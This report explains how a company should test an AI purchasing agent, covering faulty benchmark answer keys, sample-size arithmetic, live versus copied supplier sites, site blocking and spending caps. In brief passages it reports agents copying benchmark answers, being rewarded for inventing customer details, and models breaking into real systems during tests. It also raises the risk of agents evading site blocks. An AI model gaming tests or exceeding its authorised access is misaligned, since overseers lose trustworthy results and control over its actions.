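Rabanser and colleagues' study used 26 airline tasks from a set of 50. It left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. In Princeton HAL's results, OpenAI's older model o1 scored 49.6% on all 50 tasks and 72.3% on the 26 sound ones, so it must have scored about 25% on the faulty ones.

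*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an error in the τ²-bench answer key. A customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of the others. The agent cancels both and correctly adds $402 and $306 to get $708. The answer key lists $1,628 because it includes reservations the customer asked to cancel, so the agent fails.

Wrong answer keys distort measures of predictability as well as accuracy. If the key marks a correct answer wrong, an agent that was rightly confident in that answer looks overconfident. Most models' predictability improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks. Errors can also inflate an agent's score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that some τ-bench tasks have empty answer keys. If the correct outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing can pass.

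Reviewers for *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) rechecked a sample of failures from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the failure verdicts wrong. In most of these cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task was broken. They found no errors in 24 failures from WorkArena, where a program checks the state of the records. That is encouraging for purchasing, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

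The software that applies the answer key can also fail. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the published records of HAL, the leaderboard whose software Rabanser and colleagues used. On tasks involving τ-bench's database, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than one built for τ-bench. τ-bench grades a conversation only if it ends in a recognised way, and the general-purpose agent's conversations often didn't. The grader had marked only 51% of them, and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the gap disappeared. Liu found that the grader had run 98% of the time for the kind of harness built for τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues used that kind, so this fault probably affects their results very little.

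Liu also found that the recorded cost was exactly twice the true cost in 70 of 134 runs, and that some records listed the grader's actions as the agent's. Regrading four old τ²-bench files with newer software lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points, and the software did not stop with an error. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three HAL faults within five weeks. They added notes to the leaderboard but did not correct the numbers.

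Even a few faulty answer keys could determine whether the purchasing agent passes. If 2% of the keys wrongly reject good orders, a perfect agent scores 98% and misses the 98.75% target. If a key accepts any gloves at $25 a box, the agent can buy latex every time and pass.

### A test for the purchasing agent

The company should start by defining failure in writing. Pan and colleagues, in their work on reliability engineering, hold that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. In the example, failures would include the wrong goods, price, quantity or address, a seller the company has not approved, a duplicate payment, and an order missing from the books. An order that the agent correctly refers to a person is not a failure, but the company should count these referrals too, because an agent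 could otherwise pass the test by referring every order.

The best source of test tasks is the company's own past orders. Testers can run them in a copy of the finance system, with imitation supplier websites and a payment service that moves no money. The copy should show the records as they stood before the original order. Princeton HAL found agents going straight to public copies of the GAIA benchmark's answers, and a purchasing agent could similarly cheat by finding the original order and copying it. Results from these tests may not fully carry over to live websites.

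Past orders contain human mistakes, so two people should agree on the right outcome for each one. Where several products would do, the answer key should list them all. The test set should also include requests that should not lead to a purchase, such as one that exceeds the department's budget.

Testers should check the grader before using it on the agent. A script that does nothing should fail every task that requires a purchase, and a set of correct orders entered by hand should all pass. Orders with planted errors, such as latex gloves or a second payment, should fail. During the real test, the company should confirm that the grader marked every run, and a person should read every failure and a sample of the successes.

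A smaller set of perhaps 50 orders, run five times each, is enough for a first look at consistency. Testers can then repeat those orders with the requests reworded the way managers write them, and with faults added to the tools. One fault should be a payment that succeeds but returns a timeout. The agent should check whether the supplier has the order before trying again. An agent that pays again without checking is not ready for deployment, even if its average score is high.

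### How many runs are enough

A run of successes proves less than it may seem to. If an agent fails with probability r on each order, independently, its chance of getting through n orders without a failure is (1 − r)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, the company needs a test that an agent with failure rate r would pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

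For a failure rate of 0.1%, n is 2,995, or about 3,000 runs without a single failure. A handy approximation is n = 3/r. For the company's overall limit of 1.25% failed orders, 240 clean runs are enough. If some runs fail, the test must be longer:

| Failures in the test | Runs to show a rate below 1.25% | Runs to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 380 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 500 | 6,300 |
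| 3 | 620 | 7,800 |

The company must decide before the test how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. If it keeps adding runs until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Short tests also reject many good agents. An agent that fails on 0.5% of orders is well within the 1.25% limit, but has only a 30% chance of completing 240 orders without a failure. The agent that is 99.9% reliable per action fails on about 1.2% of orders, so it barely meets the limit and has only a 6% chance of passing the test.

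The company can deal with this by running 3,000 different past orders, about six weeks' worth, once each. It might require that the agent make no unauthorised payments. Meeting that condition would show that their rate is below 0.1%, or two a month. The company could also allow up to 27 failures of other kinds and still show that these affect fewer than 1.25% of orders. An agent that fails on 0.5% of orders would almost certainly meet this second condition. Having a person check every result would cost $9,000, at $3 each, so the grader has to mark most of them.

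The 3,000 orders need to be different because repeated runs of the same order are not independent. If an agent misreads a supplier's price list in one run, it will probably misread it when the order is run again. Running 600 orders five times each also gives 3,000 runs, but if the correlation between failures on the same order is 0.5, those runs provide about as much evidence as 1,000 different orders. The mix of suppliers and products should also match the orders the agent will handle.

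It isn't practical to rule out the rarest errors through repeated test runs. The company was prepared to accept one mistaken $20,000 order every ten years, or one in 240,000 orders. To show that the rate is below that, it would need about 720,000 runs without such an error. It can instead test requests that are likely to cause confusion between boxes and single items, but the failures it finds won't show how often the error happens in normal use. For this risk, the company has to depend on a quantity limit in ordinary software, which is much easier to test because it should refuse an order for 800 boxes every time.

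Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. Pan and colleagues advise recording every change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. This includes upgrades to a better model. *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, an analysis by Toloka, a company that sells AI training and test data, compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5. One version of GPT-5.6 beat its predecessor on seven of eight public agent tests, but the newer generation did worse in Toloka's own business workflows. Two-thirds of the regressions involved a wrong value in a record or an unnecessary action, such as a duplicate ticket. A purchasing agent that repeated actions in this way would order the gloves twice.

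Toloka points out that normal variation between tests hides drops of 4 to 9 points, and that only a comparison on the same tasks reveals them. The company should therefore give the old and new versions identical orders and examine the orders where the results differ. If 5 orders fail only with the old version and 15 fail only with the new one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. That is enough reason to keep the old version running while someone reads the traces of the 15 orders that failed only with the new one.

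## How far results on test websites carry over to the open web

The example company tests its agent on imitation supplier websites, so the agent can pass without using a real one. Real suppliers redesign their pages, run out of stock and sometimes block automated visitors. The company therefore needs to know how much lower the agent's success rate will be on the sites where it will shop.

### Saved pages, copies and live sites

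*Saved pages* are snapshots of a real website. They never change, but they leave the agent little room to explore. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that an agent can only follow the path someone recorded. If the recorded path to a pair of gloves goes through the search box and the agent opens the product menu instead, the test has no page to show it.

A *self-hosted copy* is a working imitation of a website that testers run on their own computers. The agent can click on anything the builders included and pay with imaginary money, and the testers can reset the database after each run. Good copies take a lot of work to build, so benchmarks contain few of them. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) count only four websites in WebArena, one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind.

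A *live site* is the real thing, and it may have changed since the last run.

| | Saved pages | Self-hosted copy | Live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can testers repeat a run exactly? | Yes | Yes, after a reset | No |
| Changes in layout, price and stock | None | Only those the testers add | Constant |
| Logins | None | Test accounts | Real accounts, which testers often avoid |
| Pop-ups | Only those in the snapshot | Only those the testers add | Vary by visit and country |
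| Blocks on automated visitors | None | Normally none | Common, though testers often drop the sites that use them |
| Misleading design and hostile text | Only what the snapshot contains | Only what the testers plant | Present, but outside the testers' control |
| Payments and deliveries | None | Simulated | Real |

To study how sellers might manipulate purchases, testers can safely add misleading design (such as a pre-ticked subscription box) or hostile text (writing meant to give the agent new instructions) to a copy of a website. However, these tests cover only the tricks the testers thought of.

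Copies also tend to lack the technical complications of real sites. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) mention elaborate date pickers, pages that load more items as the user scrolls, and content embedded from other websites. Many shops embed their card form this way, so an agent tested only on copies may first encounter embedded content when it is about to pay.

### The drop from 90% to 61%

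In early 2025 several developers reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected the tasks were too easy, so they built a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. To build it, they checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of saved pages from 2023, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They kept some of the sound tasks, rewrote others and added new ones. They left out sites with strong protection against automated visitors.

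Xue and colleagues then tested six agents. They started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google. At least two people graded every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%.

WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the drop from about 90% to 61% mainly reflects harder tasks and stricter grading rather than the gap between test websites and the open web. Results from two tests on live websites can therefore differ by almost 30 points. This comparison doesn't measure how much performance an agent loses when it moves from a copy of a site to the original.

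The kinds of failure are more useful to a purchasing company than the scores. Errors in filtering and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's failures, and it often missed limits on numbers and dates. A request for medium nitrile gloves under $25 a box, delivered by Friday, depends on applying such filters and limits correctly. Operator succeeded on 83.1% of tasks that took a person five steps or fewer. Across all six agents, the average success rate was about 32 points lower on tasks of six to ten steps than on these shorter tasks. The example order has seven actions on the supplier's website, and some of them, such as entering an address, take several steps.

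The 2025 scores are now out of date. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web in spring 2026. Operator scored 58.3% with the same kind of automatic judge, so the best score among these agents rose by about 25 points in roughly a year. Stronger models have come out since.

Xue and colleagues developed the judge, WebJudge. It uses a language model to list what the task requires, pick out the relevant screenshots, and decide from these and the agent's actions whether the run succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with human graders on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This is accurate enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but because WebJudge disagrees with people on about one run in seven, it can't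 show whether the purchasing agent fails on fewer than 1.25% of orders. The company is better off checking the contents of the basket directly.

### One benchmark, eleven ways of running it

Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Akkil and colleagues audited WebVoyager's 643 tasks and compared 11 published results. Only three of the 11 included the country where the agent ran, although websites' layouts, languages and cookie notices vary by country. In three results, tasks were treated as failures when a site stopped the agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. The other eight included no explanation of how these cases were handled.

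Some developers also changed the test. The team behind the agent Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues found that many were merely difficult. The Browser Use team also had people recheck only the runs that its automatic grader had failed or could not decide, so corrections could only raise the score. The team behind another agent, Skyvern, changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier.

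More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had since passed, and developers moved them forward by different amounts. Booking a hotel for eight months ahead takes more clicks through a calendar than booking one for next week, so the choice of date changes the task's difficulty.

Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each task specifies the website the agent must use, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. Two people grade each run against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator scored 68.6% on this version, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original. The two versions differ in their tasks as well as their rules, so the 18-point drop can't be attributed to lax evaluation alone.

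Success rates also varied widely between sites. Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% on Booking.com. A company that buys from ten suppliers should therefore expect success rates to vary between their sites. Even the perfect score on Apple's site comes from only 35 tasks, too few to rule out a failure rate of 8%.

### Many sites or many tasks per site

WebRetriever takes the opposite approach and covers as many websites as possible, with 1,550 tasks on 800 sites. Dong and colleagues included consumer, professional and business websites, starting with the busiest in each of eight sectors and adding specialised ones. This breadth makes it a better test of how well an agent handles unfamiliar sites, but about two tasks per site are too few to show whether an agent will be reliable on any one supplier's site.

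Dong and colleagues also distinguish between finding the right page and completing the task. An agent can, for example, open the correct glove listing and still choose the wrong size. One part of the benchmark tests whether the agent can reach the page it needs. Another gives it written instructions for operating the site, as a company might do for its regular suppliers. In the third, the agent must also extract the correct information. Results differed substantially between the parts, and Dong and colleagues conclude that reaching the right page is a poor predictor of completing the task.

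Their automatic judge uses evidence that a purchasing company could also collect. Besides the final screenshot and the agent's actions, it reads the requests the browser sends to the website. These can contain details a screenshot misses, such as which filter the agent applied. For an order, they might include the product code and quantity.

The benchmark is less realistic in that its designers chose tasks with stable answers and required each extraction task to have a single correct answer. Most purchases depend on prices and stock levels, which change often.

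### Why tests stop before the payment

Few tests on live websites go as far as a purchase. If each of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web were a $150 order, testers who ran every task five times would buy $225,000 worth of goods. They also can't reset a real shop's database afterwards, and a fake order wastes the seller's time. Awadallah and colleagues stopped their agent from making real bookings, logging in to real accounts or checking out on live sites because these actions alter other companies' records and create legal risk.

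A test agent usually has no real name, address or card to enter. The original version of WebTailBench, a benchmark of less common web tasks, penalised agents that stopped at the page for customer details, even when they could continue only by making those details up. This scoring rewarded agents for inventing customer information, which should worry anyone buying an agent.

WebTailBench v1.5, which Awadallah and colleagues introduced with their Fara-1.5 models, gives two scores. *Process success* measures whether the agent took the right steps up to the critical point, where it would have to commit the user to something irreversible. A judge model marks each run against a list of criteria, and a score of 80% counts as a success. *Outcome success* also requires the correct final state, but an agent that properly stops at the critical point can pass.

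| | Process success | Outcome success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent built on GPT-5.4 | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 72.9% | 40.2% |

The GPT-5.4 agent scores 22 points lower on outcome than on process. An agent that opens the right shop, searches sensibly and then puts the wrong gloves in the basket could pass on process and fail on outcome, so the outcome score matters more to a buyer. Neither score shows whether the agent can pay correctly, because it never pays in these tests.

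Awadallah and colleagues built six imitation websites, including an e-mail service and a marketplace, so that agents could practise the final step. They recorded people using a real site and gave the recordings to an AI coding agent, which built a working copy. People reviewed the copy and the coding agent corrected it, usually over three to five rounds. After each practice run, software compared the site's database with its state before the run, and a judge model checked that the practising agent had made the intended change and no other. On a shopping site, this would reveal a duplicate order even if the agent's final message mentioned only one.

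The method is cheap enough for a company to consider copying its main suppliers' websites. The copies will mostly reproduce what happened in the recordings, so a copy may lack an out-of-stock message if nobody ran into one while recording. Testers also need to make sure the copy isn't connected to real systems. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during misconfigured tests that the models had been told were simulations.

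### When a site refuses the agent

Published scores mostly measure how agents perform on websites that don't block them. Online-Mind2Web leaves out heavily protected sites. Awadallah and colleagues used a browser service that reduces blocking, and when a site still blocked a task, they reran it without the service. These choices are reasonable for comparing models, but they make the scores less informative about purchasing agents, which can't buy from suppliers whose websites block them.

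Amazon has used technical blocks, its terms of service and the courts against shopping agents. Its main court case concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself to websites. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the assistant.

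Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put it on hold and overturned it on 4 August. Writing for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had broken either law.

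WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. But Smith confined the ruling to the facts before the court, left other kinds of legal claim open, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, relying on contract law. The August ruling does not settle whether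 a shop can enforce terms that ban agents.

Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists Amazon's stated concerns as security, privacy and transparency. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta maintains that the agent can't see passwords. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

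Perplexity's victory gives the example company little protection, because the company is the user and accepted the suppliers' terms when it opened its accounts. It should read those terms, ask its main suppliers for written permission and find out whether they accept orders through a direct data connection. If a supplier refuses, the agent should stop, record the refusal and pass the order to a person. The agent should not disguise itself or try to solve a CAPTCHA. Akkil and colleagues call solving CAPTCHAs both unrealistic to expect of agents and ethically problematic.

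The cost of a refusal is manageable if the agent handles it properly. Suppose the agent is blocked by a supplier that receives 10% of the company's orders, or 200 a month, and an employee paid $36 an hour needs ten minutes to place each one by hand. The extra labor costs $1,200 a month. The greater danger is that the agent gets around the block by buying from an unapproved seller.

### Measuring the gap on the company's own suppliers

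No public benchmark includes the company's particular suppliers, so the company has to measure the gap itself. It can do this by running the same orders on copies of the suppliers' websites and on the live sites:

1. **Choose the orders.** Take 20 past orders from each of ten main suppliers, and ask those suppliers to allow the test.
2. **Run each order as a pair.** On the same day, run it once on the copy and once on the live site, with the same model, instructions, browser and location. The agent should also identify itself in the same way as it will in real use.
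3. **Stop at the full basket.** On the live site the agent halts just before action 9, the payment. Testers compare the basket, price and address with the correct answer and then empty the basket.
4. **Update the answer.** Shortly before each live run, a person checks the current price and stock. Delivery deadlines should be relative, such as "within ten days".
5. **Repeat on other dates.** Five dates over several weeks would give 1,000 pairs.

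Suppose the results look like this:

| | Correct on live site | Wrong or unfinished on live site |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on copy | 952 | 37 |
| Wrong or unfinished on copy | 5 | 6 |

The agent succeeds on 98.9% of orders on the copies, which meets the company's 98.75% target, but on only 95.7% on the live sites. Only the pairs with different results affect the gap:

gap = (37 − 5) / 1,000 = 3.2 percentage points

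If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points either way. To find out whether they are, someone needs to go through the 37 orders that failed only on the live sites and sort them by cause:

| Cause | Orders | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's redesigned page reset the quantity to one box | 20 | Update the copy; compare the basket with the purchase order before payment |
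| The site blocked the agent | 9 | Seek permission or order another way |
| The agent mishandled a pop-up or pre-selected option | 5 | Add the feature to the copy and retest |
| The item sold out after the person checked it | 3 | Correct the answer key |

Two people should independently sort the failures by cause, because it is tempting to blame the website for the agent's mistakes. Akkil and colleagues allow a retry only when the cause is clearly external, such as a CAPTCHA or an outage, and never for an error or bug in the agent. The company can use this rule to see how the agent performs when sites are working, but it should also keep the results of the first attempts, because real orders will run into the same blocks and outages.

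Three of the 37 orders were not failures if the agent correctly reported that the item had sold out. The nine blocked orders count as referrals to a person if the agent stopped and reported them. That leaves 25 failures, and adding the six orders that failed on both versions gives a failure rate of 3.1%. Without the redesigned page, the rate would be 1.1%, which is within the limit.

The decision now depends on how often suppliers redesign their pages in ways that confuse the agent, and the test provides little evidence about that. The 1,000 pairs cover ten suppliers on five dates, or 50 supplier-days, and one of those went badly. The true share of bad supplier-days could be from under 0.1% to about 11%. The company would learn more by spreading the same 1,000 pairs over more dates, with fewer orders on each. Five orders per supplier on each of 20 dates would cover 200 supplier-days.

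The live figure does not cover payment or the steps after it. To include them, the company can let the runs on the copies continue to the end and measure how many correct baskets become correctly paid and recorded orders. If the share is 99.5%, the estimated success rate for complete orders on live sites is 0.957 × 0.995, or about 95.2%. This is probably optimistic, because a real payment page may include a bank's identity check that the copy lacks. Only a limited trial with real orders can test that step.

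Copies of websites are better for comparing versions of the agent, because a difference in results can't come from a supplier changing its site between tests. Results from live websites should count for more when deciding whether to let the agent buy unsupervised, even though nobody can repeat them exactly.

The copies also need regular updates. If the 47% of Mind2Web tasks that stopped working over two years failed at a steady rate, about 8% of the tasks still working went out of date every three months. At that rate, 16 of the company's 200 test orders would need repair each quarter. A small set of live runs every week would show which orders need repair and when a supplier has started to block the agent.

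## Limiting what an agent spends on computing and tools

The company pays its model provider for every call the agent makes, and some tools also charge fees. For the purchasing agent, this bill is normally tiny compared with the $300,000 of goods it orders each month. But a run that gets stuck can cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary one, and nothing in the basic loop stops it. The company therefore needs a hard cap, a limit beyond which software outside the model blocks further spending.

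### Why the bill is hard to foresee

Suppose the agent starts each order with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each tool result adds another 2,000. Because the harness sends the whole history every time, a run of n model calls uses this many input tokens:

input tokens = 5,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2

An order with 12 tool calls needs 13 model calls and 221,000 input tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that costs $0.44. Doubling the tool calls to 24 raises the usage to 725,000 tokens and more than triples the cost, to $1.45. If an address form keeps returning an error and the agent makes 200 tool calls, the run uses 41 million tokens and costs $82.

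Providers partly offset this growth by charging much less for text they have processed recently, a practice called caching. Even so, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that rereading old text was the largest cost at every stage of the work they analysed. The discount also expires. Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that Uber extended its cache lifetime from five minutes to an hour because engineers often left sessions idle for longer than five minutes. A purchasing agent could also lose the discount while it waits for someone to approve a payment.

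*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost that one stage of a run passes on to the next by multiplying the number of tokens the earlier stage adds to the history by the number of later calls. If the agent opens a 20,000-token catalogue page with ten model calls left, that page adds 200,000 tokens to the bill. The harness can avoid most of this by keeping only the price and product code.

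Retries and sub-agents multiply the number of calls. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a task, with its own history. Suppose a sub-agent's software tries each failed call three times, its harness repeats the whole step three times, and the main agent starts the sub-agent three times. One broken page then produces 27 calls.

### How much the cost of a task varies

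Bai and colleagues gave eight models 500 software-repair tasks and ran each task four times per model. On average, the most expensive of a task's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. A budget based on the average will therefore be about right for most runs but badly wrong for a few.

Spending more did not reliably improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Agents also kept using tokens on tasks they could not solve. On the 100 tasks that every model failed, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per task than on the tasks that every model solved, while the difference was under half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

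Neither people nor models predicted token use well. Of the tasks experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. When the models inspected a task and estimated their own token use, their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to guess too low. Two models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task. Newer models may do better, and purchasing is more uniform than software repair, so the company should measure the variation in its own runs.

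Forecasts improve once a run is under way. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small statistical model on recorded runs and had it update its forecast after every call, using signs such as the length of the last input and the number of calls without progress. They collected 11,712 runs by six language models. Forecasts made before a run began were on average 2.2% less accurate than those of the best competing method, but forecasts made after calls had finished had an error 27.8% smaller than the best competitor's.

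Ouyang and colleagues then replayed 288 recorded runs, using the forecasts to decide when to stop each one. In the replay, this policy used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. But a run could reach its end without solving the task, so the replay doesn't show how many successful runs each policy would have kept.

The forecasts also transfer poorly to unfamiliar work. On a new type of task, they were at first less accurate than the agents' own estimates, but more accurate after training on 20 tasks of that type. The example company will have thousands of recorded orders to train on, but it needs a fixed cap as well as the forecast, because a forecast can be wrong about a run that is out of control.

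### Setting a cap from trial costs

The 3,000 test orders from before deployment give the company a distribution of costs. Testers should set a generous limit for these runs, perhaps $50, because a tight one would hide the expensive cases that the company wants to learn about. Suppose the results look like this:

| Model cost of the run | Runs | Average cost | Correct orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 | 2,850 | $0.45 | 2,842 |
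| $1 to $2 | 105 | $1.40 | 102 |
| $2 to $4 | 30 | $2.80 | 26 |
| $4 to $8 | 9 | $5.00 | 3 |
| Over $8 | 6 | $40.00 | 0 |

The six most expensive runs account for 13% of the total cost and produced no correct orders. A $1 cap would let 95% of runs finish, but it would stop 150 runs, 131 of which would have ended in a correct order.

When the cap stops a run, an employee has to place the order by hand, which takes ten minutes and costs $6. Assume for now that the expensive failures are obvious ones, so that an employee would have to place those orders anyway. The cap then adds labor only for orders that the agent would have completed correctly:

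| Cap per run | Runs stopped | Would have succeeded | Model cost saved | Extra labor | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 150 | 131 | $366 | $786 | −$420 |
| $2 | 45 | 29 | $279 | $174 | +$105 |
| $4 | 15 | 3 | $225 | $18 | +$207 |
| $8 | 6 | 0 | $192 | $0 | +$192 |

A $4 cap saves the most, although it is about nine times the cost of a typical run. But if the expensive runs end in wrong purchases that cost the company $60 each, stopping them early is worth more, and a $2 cap saves the most.

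A cap on each run does not limit total spending. A normal day's 95 orders cost about $50 in model use, but if a supplier's redesigned page sent every run into a loop, each run would reach the $4 cap and the same orders would cost $380. A daily cap of $150 would halt the agent after about 37 such runs, and an alarm at a lower level could alert someone sooner.

The company should recalculate these figures from live runs, and again whenever it changes models. Bai and colleagues found that, on the same coding tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

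### Reserving money before each call

Software that only adds up past costs will notice an overrun after it has happened. To prevent one, the software has to set money aside before each call, which is called a reservation. Suppose a run has $0.80 left of its $4:

1. **Estimate.** The software works out the most the next call could cost. With 40,000 input tokens at $2 per million and a reply of at most 4,000 tokens at $10 per million, the maximum is $0.12.
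2. **Reserve.** It subtracts $0.12 from the budget, leaving $0.68.
3. **Call.** It sends the request to the model.
4. **Settle.** The provider reports an actual cost of $0.09. The software returns the unused $0.03, so $0.71 is left.
5. **Refuse.** If the estimate for a later call is more than the remaining budget, the software does not send that call. The run ends or passes to a person.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, built and tested software that works this way. If a call fails, the software treats the whole reservation as spent as a precaution, because the company can't always tell at once whether the provider will charge for the call.

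The method keeps spending below the cap only if the estimate is never too low and the provider enforces the maximum reply length, reports usage accurately and doesn't change its prices. Khan cites bug reports of missing usage data, so the company should also compare its own totals with the provider's invoice.

Khan compared this approach with five common arrangements, using an agent that kept retrying a task with a budget of $0.02. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while the reservation software never did. Three limited steps or turns instead of cost. The other two tracked cost but checked it only after each call, so they always allowed the call that exceeded the budget.

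These runs used settings that make a model behave almost identically each time, so the 30 out of 30 result shows how the arrangements work but isn't a failure rate to expect in practice. Using reservations also produced no overruns in another 160 runs with more varied behavior. For a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimates worked as well as Khan's software, so the company doesn't need anything elaborate.

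In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose giving each agent a formal contract that limits its tokens, calls, time and money. Because nobody knows how many tokens a call will use until it returns, their monitor can refuse the next call but can't stop a single call from going over the limit. In one of their experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

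Both accounts are right about different quantities. Software can know the maximum cost in advance if every part of the price has a ceiling, but it learns the actual cost only afterwards:

| | Known before the call | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Approximate input length; maximum reply length | Actual reply length; hidden reasoning; caching discount |
| Tool with a fixed fee | The price | Whether the provider charged for a failed attempt |
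| Tool billed by time or data | The maximum, if the tool accepts a limit | The actual charge |
| Whole run | Calls made and time used so far | Whether the spending produced a correct order |

Hidden reasoning is the main exception to the method. Many models work through a problem in text that the user doesn't see, and providers bill for this text. Khan found that the limit on reply length does not always cover it, so the actual charge could exceed the $0.12 maximum in the example. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own settings for reasoning effort or reasoning tokens, and using reservations as a second safeguard. Early estimates of how much to reserve for reasoning were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

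Khan's standard estimator was cautious, reserving 4 to 6 times what calls actually cost. A single agent gets the excess back after each call, so the main effect is that it can't use the last part of its budget. In one trial with a $0.05 budget, the software accepted 22 tasks and refused 18, although only about $0.04 was spent. Many sub-agents working at once tie up more of the budget, because each holds its own oversized reservation.

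Better estimates reduce the waste. A version that learned from earlier calls typically reserved about twice the actual cost. Using the provider's own token counter brought reservations to within about 10% of the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. This adds about 12 to 23 seconds over the 13 model calls in an order, a negligible delay compared with the days the gloves take to arrive.

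### When sub-agents share a budget

Suppose the purchasing agent starts two sub-agents to research a large order, and they share a budget of $10. Each needs to buy $7 of computing. Without reservations, this can happen:

1. Sub-agent A checks the budget and finds $10.
2. Sub-agent B checks the budget and also finds $10, because A hasn't spent anything yet.
3. A spends $7.
4. B spends $7.

The total is $14, even though each sub-agent checked the budget before spending. Both checks were correct when they were made, so more careful checking wouldn't help.

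The solution is to check the balance and subtract the reservation in one indivisible operation. A's request reduces the balance from $10 to $3 before the software processes B's request. The software then refuses B's request for $7. If A finishes after spending only $5, the software returns $2 and the balance rises to $5, which is still too little for B. Programmers usually make the operation indivisible with a lock, which makes other requests wait their turn, or with a database transaction.

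Khan reproduced the problem with three sub-agents running at the same time. They shared a budget of 60 thousandths of a cent, and each call actually cost 23 thousandths. Without a lock, all three sub-agents passed the check and spent a total of 69 thousandths, exceeding the budget in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 thousandths per call, only one sub-agent got through, and spending never exceeded the budget. As in the other test, the trials were nearly identical, so they show that the fault is real but not how often a business would encounter it.

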